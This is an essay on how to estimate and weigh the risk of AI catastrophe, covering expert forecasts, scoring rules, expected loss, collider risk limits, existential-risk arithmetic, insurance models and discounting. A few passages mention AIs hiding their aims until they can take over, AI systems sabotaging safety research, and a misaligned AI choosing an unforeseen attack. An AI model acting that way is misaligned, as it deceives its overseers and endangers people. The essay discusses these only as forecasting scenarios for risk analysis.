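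Lowering the threshold of harm has a much larger effect. Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk between 2025 and 2030. The experts judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if nobody took further precautions. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, whereas the 2026 panel's question required more than 800 million deaths. A headline saying that experts see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe could therefore describe this study accurately but overstate the panel's forecast for 2030 by a factor of more than thirty. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the researchers' warning against combining the 24 probabilities into one, because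 the categories overlap.

Before these studies, most figures came from individuals. Aird collected them in a database, last updated in May 2020, and warned that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers. For existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over about a century, Toby Ord gave 10%. James Fodor, replying directly to Ord, gave 0.05% but covered only one route to disaster. Paul Christiano's 10% in the same database is an expected loss, not the probability of an event. It is the share of the future's expected value that humanity loses through the risk of failing to align AI. Christiano said he had made the number up and would give a different one if asked again.

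### Three ways to justify a probability

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, says of figures like these that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless," as quoted in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). She still thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the argument more carefully. They object to governments using probabilities of AI extinction to justify laws, because a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept. They argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only by induction from past cases, deduction from a model or a record of good judgment, and that all three fail for AI extinction. They don't accuse forecasters of meaning to mislead. They like numerical forecasts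 in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel. In October 2026 they reposted the essay with "(still)" added to the title and a preface on what they are not claiming.

**Induction.** A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Philip Tetlock argues that even events that look unique belong to some wider class. Greece leaving the euro, for example, would have been the first exit of its kind, but it could also be classed as a failed negotiation or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this can work in geopolitics. For AI extinction, people have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these has any bearing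 on whether people can build superintelligence or will lose control of it.

No past record supports a precise figure for the risk of an AI catastrophe. This counts against low figures as much as high ones, because someone who puts the risk at one in a million has no reference class either.

Astronomers can estimate by deduction how often an asteroid will cause a global catastrophe, even though they have never seen one do so. They have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from these to the frequency of large ones. Physics and data from nuclear tests indicate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. AI risk can't be deduced this way because it depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and nobody has a tested model of either.

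The researcher Joe Carlsmith tried to avoid this problem by splitting the question into steps. He estimated the probability of each step and multiplied the estimates, which gave a probability of more than 10% for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI. Reviewers used the same steps and got different answers.

- Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and a forecaster gives each a 70% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The total is 0.7⁶ ≈ 12%.
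- At 50% a step the total is 1.6%, and at 85% it is 38%.

Modest disagreements about each step produce a 24-fold difference in the result. The method helps people see which step they disagree about, and they may be able to find evidence on one step even if they can't find it for the whole estimate, but it doesn't validate any of the results.

**Judgment.** Without past cases or a model, forecasters can offer only their earlier successes as a reason to trust them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who predicts that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe the prediction, because skill at forecasting elections has no obvious connection with aliens. They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are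 more likely to take up forecasting. Averaging forecasts doesn't remove a bias that most of the forecasters share.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a footnote that there are also reasons to suspect the opposite bias. They set these reasons aside because they think the people who want to restrict AI must carry the burden of proof. That principle is about freedom and doesn't help estimate the size of the risk. A reader of their essay pointed out that they also claim restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk. It's hard to see how anyone could know that if nobody can estimate the risk.

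Refusing to give a number doesn't remove the need to decide, and a decision often implies a limit on the number.

- A safety measure costs £1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster that would cost £1 trillion.
- For a government that goes by average costs, the measure is worth buying if the disaster is more than 0.1% likely.

A government of this kind that rejects the measure is acting as if the probability were below 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that help under a wide range of estimates and do no harm if the risk is negligible. That is good advice where such policies exist, but it offers little help in deciding on an expensive precaution that is worthwhile if the risk is 5% and wasteful if it is 0.01%.

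Some decisions don't need a precise estimate. One of Hanania's readers thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction called for nearly the same response, which was to cut the risk by a few orders of magnitude. Other decisions need an estimate of the risk if no one acts. A second reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid that people are certain to deflect. The chance of impact is about zero only because the deflection mission will go ahead, so it would be foolish to cancel it. With AI, "no action" is harder to define, because companies make their products more controllable for commercial reasons anyway.

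A partial solution is to ask experts for estimates under each of two stated courses of action, as Saeri and colleagues did. When their experts assumed cost-effective precautions, the number of risks they put above 10% fell from 18 to 5. These figures are still guesses, but they show how much the experts expect the precautions to help.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Scoring rules that reward honest forecasts, as the Brier score does, are called proper. Another is the logarithmic score, which gives a forecast of q a penalty of −ln(q) if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not. Suppose one person puts an event at 0.1% and another at 1%. Their penalties are:

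| Outcome | Brier, 0.1% | Brier, 1% | Logarithmic, 0.1% | Logarithmic, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event does not happen | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Event happens | 0.998 | 0.980 | 6.9 | 4.6 |

If either the 1% forecast or the 0.1% forecast is roughly right, the event almost certainly won't happen, and the two will then receive nearly the same score. An observer who initially thought them equally credible would, after the event failed to happen, give the 0.1% forecast a 50.2% chance of being the right one. The scoring rule is working properly, because that outcome is almost as likely at 1% as at 0.1% and so provides almost no information about which forecast is better.

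Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% are easier to tell apart over many events. If 300 independent events each have a 1% chance, the probability that none happens is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 74%. So if none of the 300 events happened, a forecaster who had given each a 1% chance would look wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a far more discouraging number by imagining two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always reports the true probability. The second does the same but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to make around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or around a trillion under the Brier rule, for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

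These totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so chance differences between the sets of questions outweigh the tiny difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only on the 1% of events where the second forecaster rounds up, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. If all the questions are about events with a true probability below 1%, the number falls to roughly 1,000. A human panel could hardly answer that many, but AI models could. It would still be difficult to find a thousand independent rare events related to AI catastrophe.

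The essay also argues that the logarithmic rule pushes forecasts upwards, because a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty, so someone who is unsure should lean towards the high end of their range. But if a person thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, their overall probability is the average, 5.05%. A proper scoring rule leads them to report that figure, which is also the right one to use in a decision, even though it looks high beside 0.1%.

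For forecasts that won't resolve for decades, researchers have tried reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's answers. It worked as well as ordinary scoring in a study of Covid-19 policies, and the 2022 tournament used it. The method depends on careful thought about the question being the easiest way to guess the group's answer. Now that the tournament's medians are public, later forecasters can start from 3% or 0.38%, so closer agreement in future panels may only mean that their members read the same numbers.

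### Forecasting smaller losses

Forecasters can be scored on disasters that people survive. Harford suggests that we might also learn something about larger losses from smaller ones. AIRO therefore includes forecasts for lower thresholds, such as AI-related incidents that together cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage.

The 2026 panel estimated the probability of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. The experts thought that, if the event happens, there is a 25% chance it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance it comes by 2035, which implies overall probabilities of about 15% and 31%. An expert who held all these views should lower the 2050 forecast from 62% to about 45% if 2035 passes without such an event.

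Other questions will resolve sooner. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert expected them to reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Even for questions that resolve sooner, the wording can decide the result. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released the models.

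Forecasters in one study of epidemic risk have already underestimated how quickly AI would progress. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert in biology or biosecurity put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Over ten years, those yearly risks amount to 3% and 14%. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but tests showed that it had already done so by April 2025. The epidemic forecasts themselves remain untested.

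It is less clear what we can learn about large disasters from small ones. The same physics applies to small and large asteroid impacts. But the panel expected AI's first major harm to come most often from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and a blackout caused by faulty software provides little evidence about whether a superintelligence would seize power. In the AI 2027 scenario, the AIs hide their aims until they can survive without people, so there would be few small losses to count beforehand. A small disaster could also make a large one less likely. Some of the panel's forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective laws before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

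From 2022 to 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional trees, a method for finding questions about nearer events whose outcomes would change a person's forecast of a distant one. A forecaster might put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, rising to 15% if AI systems are caught sabotaging safety research by 2030 and falling to 4% if they are not. The 5% forecast can't be tested, but people can check in 2030 whether such sabotage was caught, and the forecaster has said in advance how much that would change the forecast.

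### What an expected loss inherits

Expected-loss estimates use the same probabilities, so they also lack a reference class, a model and a track record. They also preserve the full disagreement between forecasters. With a world population of eight billion, the tournament experts' 3% chance of extinction comes to 240 million expected deaths and the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 30 million, so the two groups' expected losses differ by the same factor of about eight as their probabilities.

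Uncertainty about severity adds a second source of error to expected-loss estimates. The 2026 panel's 2% probability by 2050 covers every AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Expected deaths would be about 16 million if each catastrophe killed just over a tenth, and 160 million if each killed everybody. Narrowing that range requires forecasting how deaths are spread above the threshold, and the evidence for that is even weaker. Counting people who would have been born later widens the range enormously.

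Expected loss avoids some of the problems with thresholds, because a disaster just below the panel's cut-off adds nearly as much to the total as one just above it. But someone has to estimate a probability for every size of disaster.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to expected loss for a reason that doesn't apply to F(T). When billions of lives are at stake, even a 1% probability gives an expected loss so large that it seems to justify stopping AI development. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that a tiny chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. The policy then depends on whether the probability is 1% or 0.01%. The expected loss differs a hundredfold between these forecasts, but observing once that no catastrophe occurred gives little evidence for one over the other.

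## Expected loss: weighting probability by severity

An expected loss multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by how bad it would be. If L is the loss and E is the catastrophe,

E[L] = P(E) × E[L | E]

E[...] means "the average of", so E[L | E] is the severity, or the average loss if the catastrophe happens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies this formula to AI on the conditions that this average is finite and that the loss is zero if the catastrophe doesn't happen. If other outcomes also cause losses, the analyst has to add them.

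With a world population of eight billion, the expected deaths in two of the invented profiles are:

- Profile 1, a 10% chance of extinction: 0.10 × 8 billion = 800 million.
- Profile 3, a 30% chance that a tenth of humanity dies: 0.30 × 800 million = 240 million.

Profile 3 has a higher fixed-date probability than Profile 1 but less than a third of the expected deaths. Even if Profile 3's catastrophe were certain, its expected deaths would only equal Profile 1's.

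Expected deaths under Profile 2, the constant extinction hazard of 0.5% a year, still depend on the end date. They are about 390 million over ten years, between the other two profiles, and about 1.8 billion over fifty years, the highest of the three.

### The collider that might have destroyed the Earth

In 1999 newspapers reported fears that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State could destroy the planet. The fears were about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks. If the collider made a negatively charged strangelet, the strangelet might fuse with ordinary nuclei and keep growing until it consumed the Earth.

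Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible, but they also looked at astronomical evidence. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, and if those collisions made dangerous strangelets, the strangelets would have destroyed stars and perhaps the Moon. From the observed rate of supernovae, Dar and colleagues concluded that the chance of the collider quickly destroying the Earth during its ten-year run was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million. They called this "a safe and stringent upper bound". Busza and colleagues derived several limits from the Moon's survival, depending on their assumptions. At first they said even a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

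Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied these limits by the world population, then about six billion. A limit of 1 in 50 million allows 120 expected deaths, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows 600,000. After Kent criticised the first version of their paper, Busza and colleagues removed the reassuring remarks and wrote that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. They also tightened their limits tenfold, but the weakest still allowed 60,000 expected deaths.

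These numbers are upper limits, and the true risk may well be zero. Kent argues that anyone who relies on the limit alone should be willing to run the experiment even if the risk were exactly that high.

Dar and colleagues also made a mistake about cumulative risk when they wrote that their limit made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, each with a risk of up to one in 50 million, so the limit is compatible with a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in that time.

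Kent then asked how small the risk would have to be, and reached three answers:

1. **Less than one expected death.** With six billion people alive, the probability must be well below 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Kent guessed that most people would refuse to approve the collider if it were certain to kill more than about ten members of the public, and was confident that nobody would approve it at 120.
2. **The standard for nuclear waste.** Britain's radiation protection board expected operators of waste sites to keep reducing the risk to the people most exposed until it was below one in a million a year. Kent took a typical accident to kill about five people. That is 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year, and dividing by six billion gives a tolerable extinction risk of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year.
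3. **The same standard with future lives.** If ten billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, extinction prevents 10¹⁷ lives. That is ten million times the present population, so the tolerable risk falls to about 10⁻²² a year.

Álvaro de Rújula, who led a panel on the question at the European laboratory CERN, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Busza and colleagues replied that the theoretical arguments were convincing by themselves, which was a better response. Kent's paper shows that the astronomical limits were too weak to prove the collider safe. It doesn't show that the collider was dangerous, because Kent deliberately left the theoretical arguments aside. No astronomical limit could meet the 10⁻²² standard in practice, since the chance of an error in the reasoning behind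 it would surely be larger.

Another objection is that Kent counts the harm the experiment might do but leaves out its benefits. He concedes that basic physics might one day lead to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and that the chance of this could easily be larger than 10⁻¹⁵. But he thinks the judgment about 120 deaths already takes the benefits into account, because people would refuse to accept those deaths even though they knew what the collider was for. He adds that benefits could make a risk worth taking but couldn't make it negligible.

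Some people at the laboratories suggested an "asteroid test", under which an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids, about 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent replied that an industry could not justify killing 10,000 people a year by pointing out that far more die of natural causes.

The forecast risk from AI is far from meeting any of these standards. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a 0.3% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, which comes to at least 2.4 million expected deaths. An argument for accepting that risk has to rest on AI's benefits, which some economists try to include in their models.

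### Deaths, life-years, money and future lives

The choice of unit can change an expected loss by many orders of magnitude. A count of deaths does not reflect how long the victims would otherwise have lived. If people have an average of 40 years left at year 5, the expected loss under Profile 1 is 32 billion life-years. Moving the extinction from year 5 to year 9 reduces that to 28.8 billion, while the expected deaths stay at 800 million.

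Life-years can also reverse a ranking:

- One disaster kills 10 million people who each had 10 years left, a loss of 100 million life-years.
- Another kills 4 million people who each had 50 years left, a loss of 200 million.

Neither unit captures the harm of an AI takeover that leaves everyone alive but miserable. Quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) would, because they weight each year by how good it is.

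Analysts can combine deaths and property damage in dollars only if they put a price on a life. Some of the AI surveys imply very different prices if their alternative thresholds are treated as equally bad. Saeri and colleagues use a threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death. One threshold on the institute's dashboard of AI forecasts implies $2.2 million per death, and one that its expert panel considered implies $2 billion. The researchers probably never meant these as exchange rates, but anyone who converted the forecasts into an expected loss would have to choose one.

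Counting future people makes the largest difference. The table compares two profiles, using Kent's figure of 10¹⁷ future lives and assuming the population recovers fully after the catastrophe in Profile 3.

| Unit | Profile 1 | Profile 3 | Profile 1 is worse by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 800 million | 240 million | 3.3 times |
| Expected life-years of people alive now | 32 billion | 9.6 billion | 3.3 times |
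| Expected lives, including future ones | 10¹⁶ | 240 million | about 40 million times |

Kent suggests testing one's own view by asking whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die. People who say yes give great weight to future lives, since the number of immediate deaths is nearly the same in both cases. People who say no will want one of the first two rows.

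Philosophers disagree about how bad human extinction would be, and about whether it would be bad at all. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that extinction is enormously bad if the value of a future is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. It is less clear how bad it is on views that judge outcomes by how they affect particular people. Some philosophers think an early extinction would be good on balance because of what humans do to other animals, so on their view the expected loss from extinction would be negative.

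### Lost potential or lost expected value

Greaves's main concern is the meaning of "existential catastrophe". Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but this leaves "potential" undefined. Potential could mean the value of the best future still possible. Greaves tests this reading with the example of a global dictatorship that people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing and that would otherwise last until humans die out.

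- Suppose a free future is worth 100 and a permanent dictatorship is worth nothing.
- Before the takeover, a free future has an 80% chance, so the expected value is 80. Afterwards it has a 1% chance, so the expected value is 1.
- The best possible future is worth 100 both before and after.

On that reading, humanity has lost no potential, so the takeover isn't an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this unacceptable. She prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction (such as 50% or 90%) of the expected value of humanity's future.

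One could instead define potential as the expected value if humanity follows the best possible course from now on. Greaves rejects this definition too, because a lasting dictatorship is frightening precisely when nobody expects humanity to follow the best course. She concludes that losing potential, properly understood, is the same as losing expected value.

Greaves counts only the change in expected value that an event causes, not the change that comes from learning about it. Suppose people live for years under a dictatorship they hope to overthrow, then discover that its AI technology makes it unbreakable. Their expectations collapse when they discover this, but the catastrophe was the takeover years earlier.

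The definition of existential catastrophe covers disasters that people survive, but it makes forecasts harder to check. Whether a takeover counts depends on how likely people are to recover from it, which is itself a forecast, so two observers with different evidence could disagree about whether an existential catastrophe had already happened. Extinction is a narrower event, but forecasting it avoids that problem.

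You also can't tell from an expected loss whether there was a catastrophe in Greaves's sense. Paul Christiano's expected loss of 10% could mean a 10% chance of losing everything or a certain loss of a tenth. If the threshold for an existential catastrophe is a 50% loss, losing a tenth doesn't meet it.

### What it is worth to reduce the risk

If the expected loss is huge, even a tiny reduction in risk seems to be worth a great deal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument by assuming a future of 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting the probability of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save 100 million expected lives.

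In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) objects that this treats survival as something humanity must achieve only once. For all those lives to be lived, humanity must survive ten million centuries. Even a 10⁻⁸ chance of doing so requires an average risk below about two in a million per century, whereas many people worried about extinction put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. A seemingly tiny reduction in risk over the whole future may therefore require reducing the risk in every century enormously.

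In an earlier paper, Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, worked out the value of reducing the risk in one century. He started from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which the risk of extinction is r in every century and each century that humanity survives is worth v. Let V be the expected value of the whole future. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, and if it does, it gains v and faces the same prospects again:

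V = (1 − r)(v + V)

V = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose a policy removes a fraction f of this century's risk and has no effect on later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v + V, which equals v/r, so the gain is

f × r × v/r = f × v

The risk r cancels out. Halving a risk of 20% and halving a risk of 2% are each worth half a century of human existence. When the risk is higher, the policy is more likely to prevent extinction this century, but humanity would probably die out sooner afterwards.

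Completely removing this century's risk is worth v, the value of one century. Someone who multiplied a 20% risk by a future of ten million centuries would instead estimate the gain at two million centuries.

If a policy lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it is less valuable the higher the starting risk. Cutting the risk from 20% to 19% gains 0.05v, compared with 0.5v for a cut from 2% to 1%. Even a policy that cut the risk by a tenth in every future century would gain only about 0.56v if the risk started at 20%.

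With eight billion people alive, the value of one century, v, is 800 billion life-years, so removing a tenth of this century's risk is still worth 80 billion. Thorstad's result undermines the claim that tiny reductions in risk outweigh everything else, but it leaves a strong case for large reductions at a reasonable price. He accepts that some precautions may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today.

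The result changes if the risk later falls. Suppose it stays at r for N centuries and then drops permanently to a lower level s. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. The value of the safe future that follows is v(1 − s)/s, and the gain from the policy becomes

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

The part before the plus sign is less than one century. The rest is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future, and it can be very large. The next table gives the gain, in centuries, from removing a tenth of this century's risk when r is 20%.

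| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Profiles 1 and 2 are two extremes of this kind, each with a 10% chance of extinction over 21 years. Profile 2's hazard never falls, so removing it for a century adds one century to the expected length of the future. Profile 1 has no risk after year 5, so removing its 10% risk adds a tenth of the future's full length. If that future would last ten million centuries, the gain is a million centuries.

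Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall soon enough or far enough. Ord hopes humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail on how this would cut the risk by a factor of hundreds. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies gain less from extra consumption and so spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the danger comes mainly from technology, and that each country would rather leave the spending to others. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks this century at only 1 in 10,000, and total existential risk at 1 in 6.

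Thorstad sets aside the important argument that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period by helping people manage the other risks. Someone who expects one dangerous transition followed by lasting safety believes in something like Profile 1, under which preventing an AI catastrophe could have astronomical value. Someone who expects new dangers every century should value preventing it much less, even if both people give AI the same p(doom).

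Reducing one risk is also worth less when other risks are high. Thorstad's 2023 paper reworks a calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie about a $250 billion programme that cuts the risk of biological extinction by 1%. If that risk is 2% per century, and humanity would otherwise survive for a million years, the programme costs about 13 cents per life-year saved. If the total risk from all causes is 20% per century, the cost rises to $50. If the programme also lowers the risk only in the present century, the cost is $250. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100, so the programme is more cost-effective than those charities in the first two cases but less so in the third.

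### How an insurer would count AI losses

The formula at the start of this section covers one catastrophe. Insurers have to price events that can happen several times, with a different loss each time, so they estimate frequency and severity separately. If events arrive at a rate of λ a year and cost ξ on average, the expected loss over t years is

λ × t × ξ

- One kind of cyberattack happens every five years on average and costs £10 billion. Over ten years the expected loss is 0.2 × 10 × £10 billion = £20 billion.
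- Another happens every 500 years on average and costs £1 trillion. Over ten years the expected loss is 0.002 × 10 × £1 trillion = £20 billion.

The expected losses are equal, but the rarer attack has a 98% chance of causing no loss in those ten years. Whether a rare, huge loss is worse than its expected value suggests depends on risk aversion.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) applies this model to AI. The model is hard to apply because nobody can estimate the frequency or severity of an event they haven't thought of. Past losses are a poor guide because people tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen, a mistake the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

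Carpenter and colleagues borrow a solution from terrorism insurance. The US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind. Carpenter and colleagues propose that an agency write equally detailed scenarios for AI, such as a terrorist using AI to help carry out a nerve-agent attack on the New York subway. Underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, would then estimate how often each event would happen and how much it would cost. The agency would multiply the two estimates, add the result to the expected losses from events already observed, publish the total and repeat the process with another scenario.

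An analyst who relies only on observed events will underestimate the total. If events that have not yet been observed carry an expected loss of £20 billion a year, and the analyst thinks of events that account for only 30% of that loss, the estimate will be £14 billion too low. Imagining events can also lead to overestimates, because a vivid story can make an event seem likely. Carpenter and colleagues therefore separate the writers of the stories from the underwriters, who can judge that a frightening story has almost no chance of coming true.

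The accuracy of the total depends on the list of stories. If two stories describe versions of the same attack, adding them counts the loss twice. Nobody can check the underwriters' figures for events that never happen. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks may come in clusters, for example after someone discovers a new software weakness, and that a misaligned AI might deliberately choose a method no one had imagined.

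Extinction doesn't fit the model well, because it can happen only once. With Profile 2's hazard, λ × t × ξ would overstate the expected deaths over a century by more than a quarter.

### Heavy tails

Carpenter and colleagues also assume that the average loss per event is finite. This can fail when a distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very large losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore. A common example is a power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds z is

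P(loss > z) = (m/z)^α

Here m is the smallest loss that counts and α says how quickly larger losses become rarer.

Suppose AI incidents cost at least $1 million each and α is 1.1. Half of all incidents then cost less than $1.9 million, but the average is $11 million. Half of that average comes from incidents that cost more than $1 billion, and only one incident in 2,000 is that large. An insurer with records of 100 incidents has a 95% chance of having none that large, in which case the average in its records will be about $5.5 million, half the true figure.

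When α is 1, losses ten times as large are ten times as rare. Incidents costing $1 million to $10 million therefore add as much to the average as those costing $10 million to $100 million, and each further tenfold range adds the same amount again. The average is infinite for any α of 1 or less, so the expected loss formula gives no usable answer. An insurer could still average its past losses, but that average would tend to keep growing as more incidents came in.

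An incident can't kill more people than exist, but the average loss then depends largely on that limit. Suppose the death tolls of AI incidents that kill at least 1,000 people follow a power law with an α of 0.5, up to a maximum of eight billion. The average is about 5.7 million deaths per incident, and half of it comes from the one incident in 2,800 that kills everyone. If extinction counts as the loss of Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives, the average rises to about 35 trillion lives.

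A small error in α matters too. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the average from 5.7 million deaths to 1.4 million, and data from a few dozen small incidents would hardly be enough to tell the two values apart.

The probability of passing a threshold is just as sensitive to α. The same change cuts the chance that an incident kills more than a tenth of humanity from about 1 in 900 to about 1 in 3,500. But that probability is well defined however heavy the tail is, and it doesn't depend on whether future lives are counted.

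## Time preference: how much a later catastrophe counts

Expected deaths give a death in year 5 the same weight as a death in year 50. Economists usually give later losses less weight. With a constant discount rate of ρ a year, a loss t years from now has exp(−ρt) times the weight of the same loss today. At 3% a year, the weight is 86% at year 5, 22% at year 50 and about 0.00003% at year 500.

### Why people discount

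The British government's rules for comparing costs and benefits over time, in HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, add up three reasons for discounting:

ρ = δ + L + γg

- δ is pure time preference, which means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later. The Treasury sets it at 0.5% a year.
- L, at 1%, is mostly an allowance for disasters that might wipe out a benefit before anyone can enjoy it.
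- γg allows for growing wealth. Consumption per person grows at a rate g, here 2% a year, and γ says how fast extra money loses value as people get richer. With γ at 1, £100 is worth half as much to someone twice as rich.

Whether the full 3.5% applies to a catastrophe depends on whether the loss is measured in money or in years of life. Growing wealth makes £100 less valuable to people in 2060, but it doesn't make a year of their lives less valuable, so the Treasury leaves out the wealth term for health and uses 1.5%. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) would instead convert health into money and apply the ordinary rate. The two methods give almost the same answer if the monetary value of health rises by 2% a year.

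The wealth term also assumes that future people will be richer. If a disaster leaves them poorer, an extra pound is worth more to them than to us. Freeman and Groom therefore recommend a lower rate, 1.5% instead of 3%, for projects such as pandemic preparedness, whose benefits are largest when society is worst off. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, goes further, arguing that discount rates mislead climate policy whether they are justified by pure time preference or by expected growth.

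### A discounted loss is an average of fixed-date probabilities

Suppose humanity's existence is worth 1 unit a year for as long as it lasts. Without a catastrophe, the discounted value of the whole future is 1/ρ, or about 33 units at 3%. A catastrophe at time τ destroys everything after τ, which was worth exp(−ρτ)/ρ. Dividing the loss by the total gives the share lost, exp(−ρτ). Nobody knows τ, so the measure is the average over all the times at which the catastrophe might happen:

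discounted share lost = E[exp(−ρτ)]

A catastrophe that never happens counts as zero.

This average has a simple link to the fixed-date probability F(T). Give every horizon T a weight of ρ·exp(−ρT). The weights add up to 1, and those on horizons later than τ add up to exp(−ρτ). So exp(−ρτ) is the total weight of the horizons by which the catastrophe has already happened. Averaging over the possible values of τ gives

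E[exp(−ρτ)] = ∫₀^∞ ρ·exp(−ρT)·F(T) dT

The discounted loss is therefore a weighted average of the fixed-date probabilities for all horizons. Half the weight falls on horizons shorter than 23 years at a 3% discount rate, and on horizons shorter than 10 years at 7%.

Putting all the weight on a single horizon T gives F(T), which counts a catastrophe in full if it comes before T and not at all if it comes after. That would be the right measure for someone who cared only whether humanity was alive on that date.

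Spreading the weight over time removes the sudden jump at the cut-off. Under F(10), postponing a 10% chance of extinction from year 9 to year 11 looks better than postponing it from year 1 to year 9. At a discount rate of 3%, the two-year delay cuts the share lost from 7.6% to 7.2%, while the eight-year delay cuts it from 9.7% to 7.6%, so the longer delay counts for more than four times as much.

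### The profiles at different discount rates

In Profile 1, a 10% chance of extinction at year 5, the discounted share lost is 0.10 × exp(−5ρ). Profile 2 has a constant hazard h of 0.5% a year. The chance that extinction comes in a short interval dt around time t is h·exp(−ht)·dt, so the share lost is

∫₀^∞ h·exp(−ht)·exp(−ρt) dt = h/(h + ρ)

| Discount rate | Profile 1 | Profile 2 |
|---|---|---|
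| 0.1% | 10.0% | 83% |
| 1% | 9.5% | 33% |
| 3% | 8.6% | 14.3% |
| 5% | 7.8% | 9.1% |
| 7% | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| 33% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

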